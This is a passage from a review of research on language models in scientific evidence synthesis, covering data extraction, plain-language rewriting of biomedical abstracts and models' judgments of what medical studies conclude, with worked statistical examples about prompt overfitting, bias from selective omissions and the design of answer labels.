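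One missing value can badly distort a summary statistic. The nine medical papers in Tan and D'Souza's study had 1,391,776 participants in total, or about 154,600 per paper, but one paper accounted for 1,323,052 of them. An extractor that missed this paper and read the other eight correctly would give an average of about 8,600. Tan and D'Souza found that the models' averages were wrong in over 60% of cases, although they counted any difference from the exact figure as a failure.

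### Prompts tuned on the papers used for scoring

Researchers rarely keep the first prompt they write. For *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models’ (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues used the ChatGPT website between January and April 2024 to ask GPT-4 for six items from each of ten papers on COVID-19 models. GPT-4 gave 26 correct answers out of 60 with the first prompts, and 43 after the researchers had tried up to seven versions of each prompt.

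The prompt asking what type of model a paper used began as a single sentence. By the seventh version, it was a set of step-by-step instructions that told ChatGPT to ignore secondary methods and to answer "unspecified" if the authors did not name a type. With this version, ChatGPT answered correctly for all ten papers. Revision helped less where the answer required interpretation. With the final prompts, ChatGPT gave 28 correct answers out of 30 on basic facts about the studies, but 15 out of 30 on how the models represented human behaviour. No version of the question about compliance with public health measures produced correct answers for more than three papers.

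The team scored every version of the prompts on the same ten papers, so 43 out of 60 probably overstates how well the final prompts would do on new ones. A revision can raise the score by making the task clearer or by happening to suit the wording of these papers. Choosing revisions by score keeps both kinds, but only the first kind will help with other papers. The researchers also told ChatGPT the correct answers to questions it had got wrong and asked it how to improve the prompts, which may have brought details of the test papers into the instructions. They acknowledge this risk, known as overfitting.

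The researchers also changed some of the reference labels. Where ChatGPT persistently disagreed with a label, they went back to the paper, and in four cases they decided that ChatGPT was right. They did not recheck the items on which ChatGPT agreed with the labels, so any mistake that both had made still counted as a correct answer.

A short calculation shows how large the effect of tuning can be. Suppose a prompt is right for 80% of papers in general, and a researcher accepts it if it is right for at least seven out of eight. The chance of passing is

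0.8⁸ + 8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 ≈ 0.50

A prompt that is 80% accurate has about a 50% chance of passing a test that requires correct answers on at least seven of eight papers. If a researcher tries five different prompts with this accuracy, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.50⁵, or about 97%. Errors on the same eight papers are never fully independent, so the real chance is between 50% and 97%. The accepted prompt appears to be at least 87.5% accurate, although its true accuracy is still 80%.

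Lagisz and colleagues used this pass mark, allowed up to five rounds of revision, and set aside eight new articles from each review for a separate test. Of 90 fields, 70 passed during development, but only 48 of those passed again on the new articles. The open-source system's accuracy with GPT-4o also fell, from 72.3% on the trials used for development to 61.6% on five new ones, though with so few trials, the new set may just have been harder.

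Cinar and colleagues wrote one prompt from the original extraction form and never adjusted it to the results. This avoided tuning the prompt on the same papers used to measure its accuracy, but their figures may understate what a well-tuned prompt could achieve. The best design is to revise the prompt on one set of papers and report its accuracy on another.

### Repeating the extraction

Lagisz and colleagues also sent the same files and prompts to Elicit from different user accounts. Of 536 values, 476 (89%) were identical. Some of the others differed only in wording, and overall accuracy changed little, from 86.6% to 85.6%. The quotations Elicit gave as evidence matched in fewer than half of cases.

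In May 2025 the company made a "high accuracy" mode the default. When the team repeated the extraction in June, 412 values (77%) matched the first run exactly. The new version corrected 26 earlier errors but got 60 previously correct values wrong, and accuracy fell to 82.1%. This decline is just within what chance could produce. Even so, an update in the middle of a review could make the data extracted before and after it inconsistent.

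Two human extractors disagreed on 1.9% of a subset of 208 values, mostly about whether a paper contained items such as a data-sharing statement. Elicit differed from the agreed human answer on 10.6% of the same values. The team also used Elicit to find eight errors in the human data.

### When omissions depend on the results

If an extractor omits values at random, the remaining data are less precise but still representative. Omissions do more damage when they depend on what a paper found or how it presented its results. In *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues, who work for a medical consultancy, report evidence of such omissions. They compared 51,352 data points, extracted with OpenAI's o3-mini in early 2025, with human data from completed reviews. The model found 85% to 98% of the items, and 98% to 100% of the values it returned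 were correct. It found fewer items in papers with several subgroups, dense data or results that were not statistically significant.

The last of these is the most worrying, because it ties the missing data to the outcome. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose 40 equally large trials have tested a drug for high blood pressure. In 20 of them, the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points and the result was significant. In the other 20 it lowered it by 1 point and the result was not. The true average is 3.5 points. An extractor finds the result in 19 of the significant trials but in only 15 of the others, and it copies every value correctly. The average is then

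(19 × 6 + 15 × 1) / 34 ≈ 3.8

The extractor found 85% of the trials and recorded their results correctly, but it overstated the drug's effect by about 8% because the trials it missed had smaller effects on average. If it had missed three trials of each kind, the average would still have been 3.5.

In general, if r is the probability that the extractor finds a trial's result and y is the result itself, the expected error in the average is approximately

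bias = Cov(r, y) / mean(r)

The covariance, Cov(r, y), measures how much r and y vary together. Here it is 0.25, and dividing by 0.85 gives the error of 0.29 points. When the chance of finding a result does not depend on its size, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however many values are missing. A completeness figure alone therefore does not show whether the omissions cause bias.

The same problem can create an apparent difference between two treatments. Suppose a second drug has the same 40 results, each reported in a clear table, so the extractor misses none. Its average is 3.5 points, and the first drug appears better only because its weaker results were described less clearly.

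Papers can also drop out before extraction begins. Lagisz and colleagues excluded PDFs that Elicit could not read, mostly scans of older articles. Their accuracy figures therefore apply only to readable files, and a review that excluded such papers would lean towards recent research. The 261 reviews without a usable pair of terms also dropped out of the patient-question study. Researchers can check for such selection by comparing the papers with missing values to the rest, for example by year, number of subgroups and whether the abstract reports a significant result.

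## Rewriting technical text in plain language

A checker can check an extracted value by looking for it in the paper, but a plain-language rewrite is supposed to differ from its source, so the checker has to decide whether each difference changes the meaning. Much of the expert evidence on how well models rewrite technical text comes from PLABA (Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts), a competition for simplification software that ran in 2023 and 2024. The organisers, Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*.

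### How simplification changes a claim

The PLABA team sorted the changes people make to difficult terms into five types, then counted 21,595 such changes in human rewrites of 400 abstracts. Each type can alter a claim in a different way.

| Change | Example | Share | Risk to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | "myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" | 64.7% | The everyday word may be broader or narrower |
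| Explain | "duodenum" stays, with a definition | 19.3% | The definition may be wrong, and the source cannot confirm it |
| Omit | The term disappears | 9.1% | A condition or exception may go with it |
| Generalise | "nucleic acid amplification test" becomes "lab test" | 6.3% | The claim now covers things nobody studied |
| Exemplify | "such as Parkinson's" follows "neurodegenerative diseases" | 0.6% | Readers may think the study was about Parkinson's |

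Splitting a long sentence can also attach a detail to the wrong thing. One sentence in a PLABA abstract says that researchers compared rates of kidney failure, heart disease and death through 2014 between kidney patients and a control group. The plain version splits this sentence in two and attaches "through 2014" to the description of the control group, so readers can't tell when the follow-up ended. A human expert wrote this version, and the organisers use it to illustrate the task.

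A trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, shows how much can disappear at once. Its authors concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The patients were young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or insulin, and the drug did not affect their body mass index. An invented plain version might read: "Medicine helps young people with diabetes control their blood sugar." This leaves out:

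- the name of the drug, so "medicine" now also covers the metformin and insulin that some patients were already taking
- the dose and how often patients took it
- the placebo, so readers cannot tell what the drug was better than
- the 26-week duration
- the type of diabetes, so the claim now includes type 1, which the trial did not study
- the finding that body mass index did not change.

The plain sentence also changes the verb from past to present tense, which turns one trial's result into a general rule. Insulin does help people with diabetes control their blood sugar, so someone who checked the sentence against medical knowledge would find no mistake, even though it no longer reports the trial's result. The PLABA organisers told their raters to compare each rewrite with the abstract, not with medical consensus.

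### Readability formulas and similarity scores

Readability formulas estimate how difficult a text is from features that software can count. The Flesch–Kincaid formula gives a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The invented sentence about diabetes has 10 words and 18 syllables, which gives a grade of 9.6. Replacing "medicine" with "dulaglutide" adds one syllable and raises the grade to 10.7, so the less specific sentence scores better. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a false sentence with the same counts would get the same grade.

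Similarity scores are meant to measure whether the meaning has survived. They rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts, with similar lists for similar meanings. BERTScore, a common measure, matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other. If x_i and y_j are the embeddings of the tokens in the source and the rewrite, scaled to length 1, then

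recall = (1 / number of source tokens) × Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j)

Precision is the same calculation from the rewrite to the source, and the usual BERTScore is the F1 of the two. If a rewrite changed "26 weeks" to "26 months", nearly every token would still have a close match. But adding a helpful definition can lower the score because the source contains nothing like it.

*An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of measure to study the trade-off between readability and accuracy. Two open models, Mistral-Small 3 and Qwen2.5, rewrote biomedical abstracts sentence by sentence, and existing human rewrites of 750 abstracts served as a benchmark.

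| Average | Human rewrites | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Dale–Chall grade | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Words, relative to the original | 109% | 83% | 85% |

The models' text was simpler than the human experts' by the Flesch–Kincaid formula but about three grades harder by the Dale–Chall formula, which depends partly on how many words fall outside a list of 3,000 that US fourth-graders know. The models wrote shorter sentences than the experts but were less successful at replacing difficult words, so a researcher's choice of formula could determine which text was rated simpler.

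The authors conclude that Mistral preserves meaning about as well as people do, because both score 0.91. This is weak evidence, since no expert rated the outputs and two sets of texts can have the same average similarity but different errors. The models' BERTScores also rose with output length (a correlation of 0.6), so part of the score may reflect length. The authors attribute Mistral's advantage over Qwen to instruction tuning, and they class Qwen as a reasoning model. The study tested only one model of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from the many other differences between the two models.

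PLABA allows a direct test of automatic scores because experts rated the same outputs. BERTScore, calculated against human rewrites, correlated at 0.58 with the experts' simplicity ratings and 0.63 with their accuracy ratings. For SARI, which compares the words a program keeps, adds and deletes with those in human rewrites, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.26. The system that experts rated highest in 2023 had the fourth-lowest of 16 SARI scores. There are many good ways to rewrite a sentence, and even four human versions of each abstract captured only some of them.

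### What experts found in PLABA

In 2023, science-writing experts rated rewrites of 40 abstracts. They rated every sentence for simplicity, but only three sentences per abstract for accuracy. The organisers had chosen those three for their relevance to a patient's question. Each rating had three levels, which the organisers converted to 0, 50 and 100. In a second round, the experts also rated four sets of human rewrites without knowing which were human.

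The best system, built on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, scored 97.7 for accuracy and 91.5 for simplicity. The human rewrites averaged 96.2 and 93.6. Each system received about 240 accuracy ratings, and the model's lead in accuracy is equivalent to about seven of them being one level higher, which is too few to show that it was more accurate than people. The human sets differed more from each other. The simplest scored 97.3 for simplicity but 93.0 for accuracy, and the most accurate scored 99.2 for accuracy but 89.6 for simplicity. Another set scored about 97 on both, so a skilled writer doesn't have to give up much of either.

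In 2024, eight teams entered 19 systems, and experts rated every sentence of all 400 abstracts for simplicity, accuracy, completeness and brevity. The system with the best overall score, which used GPT-4o, scored 92.3 for simplicity and 93.1 for accuracy, but 81.2 for completeness. A smaller model trained on Cochrane's plain-language summaries had the highest accuracy (97.7) and completeness (94.7), but scored 48.8 for simplicity. No system scored above 90 for both simplicity and completeness. The organisers did not include human rewrites that year, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

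These averages make errors look rarer than they were. A completeness score of 81.2 means that between 19% and 38% of sentences lost information, depending on how many received the lowest rating and how many the middle one. An accuracy score of 93.1 likewise means that between 7% and 14% of sentences were at least partly inaccurate, or about one sentence in a ten-sentence abstract.

Expert ratings can also miss serious errors. In 2023, the GPT-3.5 system received a sentence about 308 Japanese women who had a medical examination one month after giving birth. It rewrote the sentence correctly, then added invented results in which 61.4% of the women had neck and shoulder pain. It invented them because it worked through the abstract one sentence at a time and had not yet received the real results. The raters judged accuracy on only three sentences per abstract, so an error like this could easily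 have had no effect on the score. The organisers did not search the outputs systematically for such inventions.

Raters agreed well on completeness (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.88) and faithfulness to the source (0.81), although these figures come from only three abstracts. Alpha for sentence simplicity was 0.17, because raters disagreed about rewrites that were too long but used short sentences, so the organisers added the separate rating for brevity. A single overall rating can hide such differences, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that people asked only which summary they prefer may choose a fluent one that covers too little. The simplicity ratings came from professional writers, so they don't show how well patients would understand the text.

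### Conclusions broader than the evidence

When models summarise a study, they often make its conclusion more general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category without a quantity such as "many", stated the result in the present tense or recommended an action. For example, Llama 3.3's summary of a dulaglutide trial called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the dose, duration and placebo.

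The researchers asked the model for summaries in two ways, with a simple request and with a prompt that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that had a generalised conclusion. Such conclusions appeared in 20% of the original abstracts.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
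| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less often. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. Alternatively, the accuracy prompt may have produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include a generalised sentence. The analysis did not control for length.

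For the 100 full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those that specialists write for physicians in NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Press officers and journalists have more reason to exaggerate, so they might not do as well as the specialists.

The definition is broad enough, however, to count a change from "reduced" to "reduces". The researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so the percentages measure departures from the source, many of which may be harmless. Readers do notice the wording, though. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two models to rate 18 research findings in different wordings. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, past-tense versions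 scored 0.36 points lower than general statements in the present tense. When asked how to report a moderate effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the general statement 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to people and mostly preferred "this study suggests".

Other researchers have found overstatement in newer models on related tasks. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, had seven systems write research reports from many sources, then used a model to grade whether each claim was stronger than the evidence. On one set of questions, the grader found material overstatement in 61% of claims by Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% by GPT-5.6 Luna. Giving the models the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence reduced these shares to 25% and 12%. With the instructions alone, the share for Claude Sonnet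 5 was 44%. A prompt can help, particularly when the model has the details it needs to qualify a claim. The absolute rates are less certain, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the grader's findings of material overstatement.

Asking the model for a separate check against the full text may also help. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that models overstated what related papers had established but recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check the full texts. Full texts matter because an abstract may itself sound too certain. In some fields, the model tested in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) read a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, and a faithful rewrite of the abstract would keep that extra certainty.

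### Plain text as experimental material

To measure the effect of difficult language on readers or models, researchers often compare responses to a technical text and a simplified version. This works only if the two texts differ only in difficulty. Even expert editing, as in the study by Yun and colleagues, may not ensure that. Four versions of a question built on their amifostine example show why.

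| | Technical name for the condition | Everyday name for the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drug named | Does amifostine work for xerostomia? | Does amifostine work for dry mouth? |
| Drug not named | Does medicine work for xerostomia? | Does medicine work for dry mouth? |

A study that compares only the top-left question with the bottom-right one changes both the vocabulary and the subject. If amifostine did not work but another drug did, the correct answer would be "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Scoring both against the evidence on amifostine would count a correct answer to the plain question as an error, so plain language would appear to make the model less accurate. Comparing the two questions in the top row avoids this, because the drug stays the same. Comparing the top row with the bottom row shows how much replacing the drug's name changes the answers.

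Some technical terms, such as the drug name "amifostine", have no everyday synonym. Keeping the term leaves the question difficult, explaining it makes the question longer, and replacing it with a general word makes the question less specific. A rewrite therefore can't make the question easier without also changing its length or specificity.

A plain-language version can also be longer or shorter than the original. In the study by Githinji and colleagues, the human rewrites were longer than the originals and the models' rewrites were shorter, so an experiment using either set would vary length as well as wording. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that model summaries varied widely in length and that some were harder to read than the abstracts they summarised, so researchers also need to check that the "plain" version is easier to read.

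Researchers can limit differences in length by setting the same maximum for every version. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a comparison of summaries of medical guidance, set the same 300-word limit for people and models. Texts of equal length can still contain different amounts of detail. To check this, researchers can ask experts who have not read the original to identify the treatment, dose, comparison, patients and duration from the plain version. If the experts cannot identify an item, the conditions differ in a way the researchers may not have intended.

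## Judging which way the evidence points

Researchers use models to decide what a study concludes and record it as an evidence direction, such as "higher" or "uncertain". A model may have to do any of three tasks to reach this short answer.

To judge which way the evidence points, a model may have to read the direction that a text states, as the grader in the patient-question study did with other models' answers. It may instead have to infer the direction from one study's numbers, or weigh several studies of unequal quality, as in a systematic review.

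The correct answer can depend on the task. *Med-V1* (2026), a paper on automatic citation checking, describes a clinical guideline stating that exercise before knee replacement improves patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery. In the trial that the guideline cites, the effects were small and not statistically significant, and exercise brought no lasting benefit during those 12 weeks. A model should therefore answer "higher" if it is reading the guideline, but not if it is working from the trial's results.

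### Why success at one task does not establish success at another

Reading a stated direction mostly requires understanding language. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn other models' free-text answers into labels, and two people labelled 70 of the same answers. Claude was right about 65 (93%). It did worst on the answers that people had labelled "uncertain", labelling 10 of 13 correctly. All of its "no difference" labels were correct, so it must have labelled the other three "higher" or "lower", giving undecided answers a definite direction.

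Judging direction from numbers also takes some statistics. One question in MedEvidence, the benchmark by Polzak and colleagues, is whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue compared with a placebo. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference, based on one trial in patients with Parkinson's disease. DeepSeek V3, a large open model, answered that fatigue was lower with the drug, because it had fallen significantly in the methylphenidate group but not in the placebo group. All 24 models tested got this question wrong.

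An invented example shows the flaw in that reasoning. Suppose fatigue falls by 6 points with the drug and by 4 points with the placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the drug group's fall is significant at the usual 5% level, because it is 2.4 standard errors from zero and the placebo group's is 1.6. But the difference between the groups is only 2 points, with a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5, so the trial gives almost no evidence that the drug works better than the placebo.

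Weighing several studies adds another difficulty, because the combined result can differ from every individual one. Polzak and colleagues give the example of three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders. None found a significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths, so a model answered "no difference". The reviewers answered "higher" because of the pooled risk ratio, which is the probability of survival in one group divided by the probability in the other. It was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.46, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

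If the three trials had been the same size and each had found a ratio of 1.21, each interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1. Pooling them would divide the standard error by √3, narrowing the interval enough to exclude 1. A model that counts significant trials will miss that the pooled result is significant.

Reviewers also discount weak studies. In another MedEvidence question, one trial found that starting HIV treatment early significantly raised the risk of an inflammatory complication, while a second trial found no significant difference. The model answered "higher", but the reviewers were uncertain because there were very few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the diagnosis was a subjective judgement made by people who knew which treatment each patient had received.

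Other benchmarks show wide gaps between related skills. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten models scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of medical guidelines, but 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. In those scenarios they averaged 0.770 for identifying the clinical information and 0.165 for matching evidence to it. The materials were in Chinese, so the scores may differ in other languages. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) separates recognising that a medical recommendation has changed from giving an answer that includes the whole change.

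### "No difference", "uncertain" and "insufficient data"

Models have particular trouble with these three answers, partly because the phrase "not statistically significant" can appear with more than one of them. The results below are invented.

| Evidence | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Several large trials | 0.99 (0.95 to 1.03) | No difference |
| One small trial | 0.99 (0.40 to 2.45) | Uncertain |
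| No trial measured the outcome | None | Insufficient data |

In the first row, the treatment probably changes the risk by no more than 5%. In the second, it could more than halve the risk or more than double it. Neither result is statistically significant, so a model has to use the width of the interval to tell them apart. How narrow the interval must be depends on the outcome, since a 5% change in deaths may matter even if a 5% change in mild headaches does not.

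The judgment also depends on how precise and complete the data are. One trial in schools compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for contacts of people with COVID-19. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval of 0.75 to 1.22. The reviewers called the effect uncertain, because the interval was wide and test results for staff were missing from 24% of the control schools and 17% of the daily-testing schools. The model had also used the rate ratio for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

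The reference labels also have a weakness, because they follow the reviewers' wording. The MedEvidence annotators chose "no difference" if the reviewers had written "no difference" or "no significant difference", and "uncertain effect" if the reviewers had said that the uncertainty was too great to judge. Two review teams looking at the same wide interval could therefore produce different "correct" answers by phrasing their conclusions differently. Some of the models' apparent confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" may come from the labels.

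### What MedEvidence found

In May 2025, Polzak and colleagues released MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Three annotators with one to five years of graduate education turned the reviewers' conclusions into questions and supplied the studies behind them, 329 articles in all. They had the full text of 114 articles and only the abstracts of the rest. They kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis reported usable numbers. The models were given the studies, so they did not have to search for them. They explained their reasoning and chose one of five answers.

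DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%). No model reached 60% even on the questions that rested on a single study, so the difficulty did not come only from combining studies. Models trained further on medical text did no better than the general models they came from, and often did worse.

The models were most accurate when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat less accurate for "no difference" and "insufficient data", and least accurate for "uncertain effect". They also did better when the Cochrane reviewers had rated their confidence in the evidence higher on GRADE, a four-level scale. The paper concludes that models lack scepticism towards weak studies.

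But these two patterns overlap. Reviewers mostly call an effect uncertain when the evidence is poor, so a model that avoids the answer "uncertain effect" will automatically score badly on poor evidence. A test for a separate problem with weak studies would need to compare the model's accuracy across levels of certainty among questions with the same correct answer.

Accuracy also rose with source agreement, the share of a question's studies that individually point to the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of the studies agreed with the review and 41% of the time when none did. But the team also used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study showed. When a question had only one study, this was nearly the same task as answering the question. If the model misread the study, it recorded a disagreement with the review and would probably misread the study again when it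 answered. Part of the gap between 92% and 41% therefore comes from using the same model for both tasks.

The researchers also tried an expert-guided prompt, which asked the model to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and population, grade the strength of the evidence and then answer from its summaries. This helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the best, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%. The models still did worse on low-certainty evidence. The result doesn't show that advice about evidence quality is harmful, because the prompt also replaced the articles with the model's own summaries, which may have left out numbers needed for the answer.

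All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 on other questions from Cochrane reviews and found it only 2% to 6% more accurate than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both models were weaker at classifying the quality of evidence. These figures are not a reliable guide to the accuracy of current models.

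Newer benchmarks set a broader task. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) draws on 9,107 Cochrane reviews and requires systems to find and appraise the studies as well as combine them. The researchers plan to add new reviews as they appear, because a model may have seen the conclusions of older ones during training.

### Whether models follow the documents or their prior knowledge

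Memory could inflate scores on MedEvidence too, since its reviews appeared between 2014 and 2024 and may have been in the models' training data. In the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was higher for reviews with more citations, which suggests that models remember influential findings.

Mo and colleagues tested how much models rely on the documents by changing the treatments in them. They took 203 MedEvidence questions to which the reviewers had given a definite answer, and had GPT-5-mini write four versions of each. These replaced the treatment, in both the question and the articles, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The rest of the text, including the results, stayed the same. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the versions, which left 809 altered questions. Nine models answered the original and altered questions,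 with and without the articles.

Without the articles, the models answered "uncertain" more often when the treatment was strange. With the articles, they gave much the same answers as they had for the real treatments, even when the trials described patients receiving poison. Asking the models to answer as an experienced clinician made no difference. Telling them to question implausible claims helped a little, but every model's rate of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

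The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the problem. For articles about toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs contained no sign of doubt. In other cases the model explained the oddity away, for example by reinterpreting "SIM card" as a flat and possibly absorbable material.

Changing the drug's name hardly changed the answers. This is mostly good news for a researcher who needs an extractor or a grader, because either should report what a text says whether or not it is plausible. It also suggests that memories of particular drugs explain little of the models' accuracy on MedEvidence, though a model could still have recognised a trial from its other details.

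The finding is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to weigh evidence, because a reviewer has to notice when a report cannot be right. But the experiment doesn't directly measure how well models spot poor methods, since an absurd treatment name is a different warning sign from missing data or unblinded assessors. The question also asked what the studies showed, so following them is defensible.

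### Models and experts on the same papers

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The study used 24 papers on whether a virus resembling mouse mammary tumour virus causes human breast cancer. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered 77 questions about each paper. Seven experts from one South African university, three per paper, answered the questions that required specialist knowledge, and a single trainee answered the rest. The main comparison covers 14 multiple-choice questions and four rating scales per paper, plus 75 sets of long answers.

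The experts often differed. On the multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three chose the same option 92% of the time. Most of these questions had four options, however, and three people choosing at random among four options would produce at least one matching pair in

1 − (4 × 3 × 2) / 4³ = 62.5%

of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.34, although the team considered it misleading because one different answer changes it a great deal when there are so few raters. On the rating scales, all three experts gave different scores in 20% of cases. They rarely contradicted each other outright. In only 4 of 336 multiple-choice cases did one expert conclude that a paper supported a criterion for causing cancer and another that it refuted it.

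The researchers then added each model to the experts as a fourth rater and tested whether overall agreement fell. It fell significantly with the two Gemini models but not with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano, which the researchers therefore call indistinguishable from experts. But a non-significant test on 24 papers does not establish that these models and the experts perform equally well. For that, the researchers would have had to set an acceptable gap in advance and then show that the real gap was smaller. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence, because both GPT models tended to side with the majority of experts and significantly raised agreement.

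GPT-5 also graded the long answers, scoring how much two answers overlapped on a scale from 0 to 4 without knowing which model had written them. The team checked 30 of these scores, and 10 matched the human score exactly. Most of the others were close, and an exact match is a strict test because scores had one decimal place. Two answers can overlap because they share a mistake, so a high score doesn't mean that either is accurate.

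The Gemini models graded evidence of causation much more leniently than the experts did. One paper compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, a comparison that cannot show that a virus causes cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the paper as meeting 8 of 10 criteria for a cancer-causing microbe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored it as meeting all 10.

The models also struggled to find contradictions within a paper. When GPT-5 read the full papers, it found one of the 13 contradictions that a person had identified. It found 12 when the researchers gave it only the relevant passages. GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the person had missed, but reported two others that were not real.

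The results of this study and MedEvidence can both be right. The cancer study asked for a judgment on each of 24 papers, without requiring a combined verdict on the virus. MedEvidence requires an answer to match one label exactly, whereas a model in the cancer study only had to agree with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. GPT-5 is also newer than any of the models in the original MedEvidence test.

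### How the answer options shape the verdicts

If a prompt offers only "higher", "lower" and "no difference", the model has to give a definite verdict even when the text is cautious. Adding "uncertain" gives cautious texts their own label, and also adding "insufficient data" splits them into two groups. MedEvidence has all five options, while Mo and colleagues used four and defined "uncertain" to include a lack of usable data. A hypothetical set of 40 questions shows how much the choice of labels can affect accuracy.

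| Reviewers' answer | Model: uncertain | Model: insufficient data | Model: no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain (20 questions) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Insufficient data (20 questions) | 3 | 12 | 5 |

With separate labels, the model is right on 16 of the 40 questions, or 40%. If the researcher merges "uncertain" and "insufficient data" after the model has answered, the same answers are right on 25 questions, or 62.5%. Offering the merged label in the prompt could also change the answers.

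The definitions of the labels matter as much as the labels themselves. Neither MedEvidence prompt explained how "uncertain effect" differed from "insufficient data" or "no difference", although the annotators had written rules for this. Mo and colleagues defined their options, but they described "higher" as a higher or better outcome and "lower" as a lower or worse one. A drug that reduces deaths makes the outcome both lower and better, so a model could reasonably choose either label.

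Listing an option can make a model more likely to choose it. When Mo and colleagues asked models questions without giving them any articles, the models expressed uncertainty less often in free text than in multiple choice, where "uncertain" was one of the options. Some free-text answers gave confident explanations of how a toxic substance would work as a treatment. A multiple-choice test may therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with ordinary users.

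Strict answer formats can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to how well it judges evidence. Eight of the 24 models in the first MedEvidence test gave one of the five permitted answers less than 60% of the time, and the scoring software counted any other response as wrong. In the cancer study, the researchers dropped the questions that allowed several answers because experts had ticked opposing options and some models had selected every option.

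Converting verdicts into numbers can also hide differences. The form in the cancer study scored a criterion 1 if the paper supported it, −1 if the paper refuted it, and 0 if the results were inconclusive or the paper had not examined it. A paper that supports two criteria and refutes two others therefore has the same total as a paper that examines none. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the count for each answer before merging answers or adding scores. They can also give the model the same definitions as the human labellers, including how narrow an interval must be to count as "no difference".

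## How far a grader's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions

Changing the permitted answers or their definitions changes what a grader has to decide, but researchers can also reword the instructions without changing either. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". Both instructions ask for the same decision, so any difference in the answers should come from the wording or from random variation between runs.

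### Separating wording from noise

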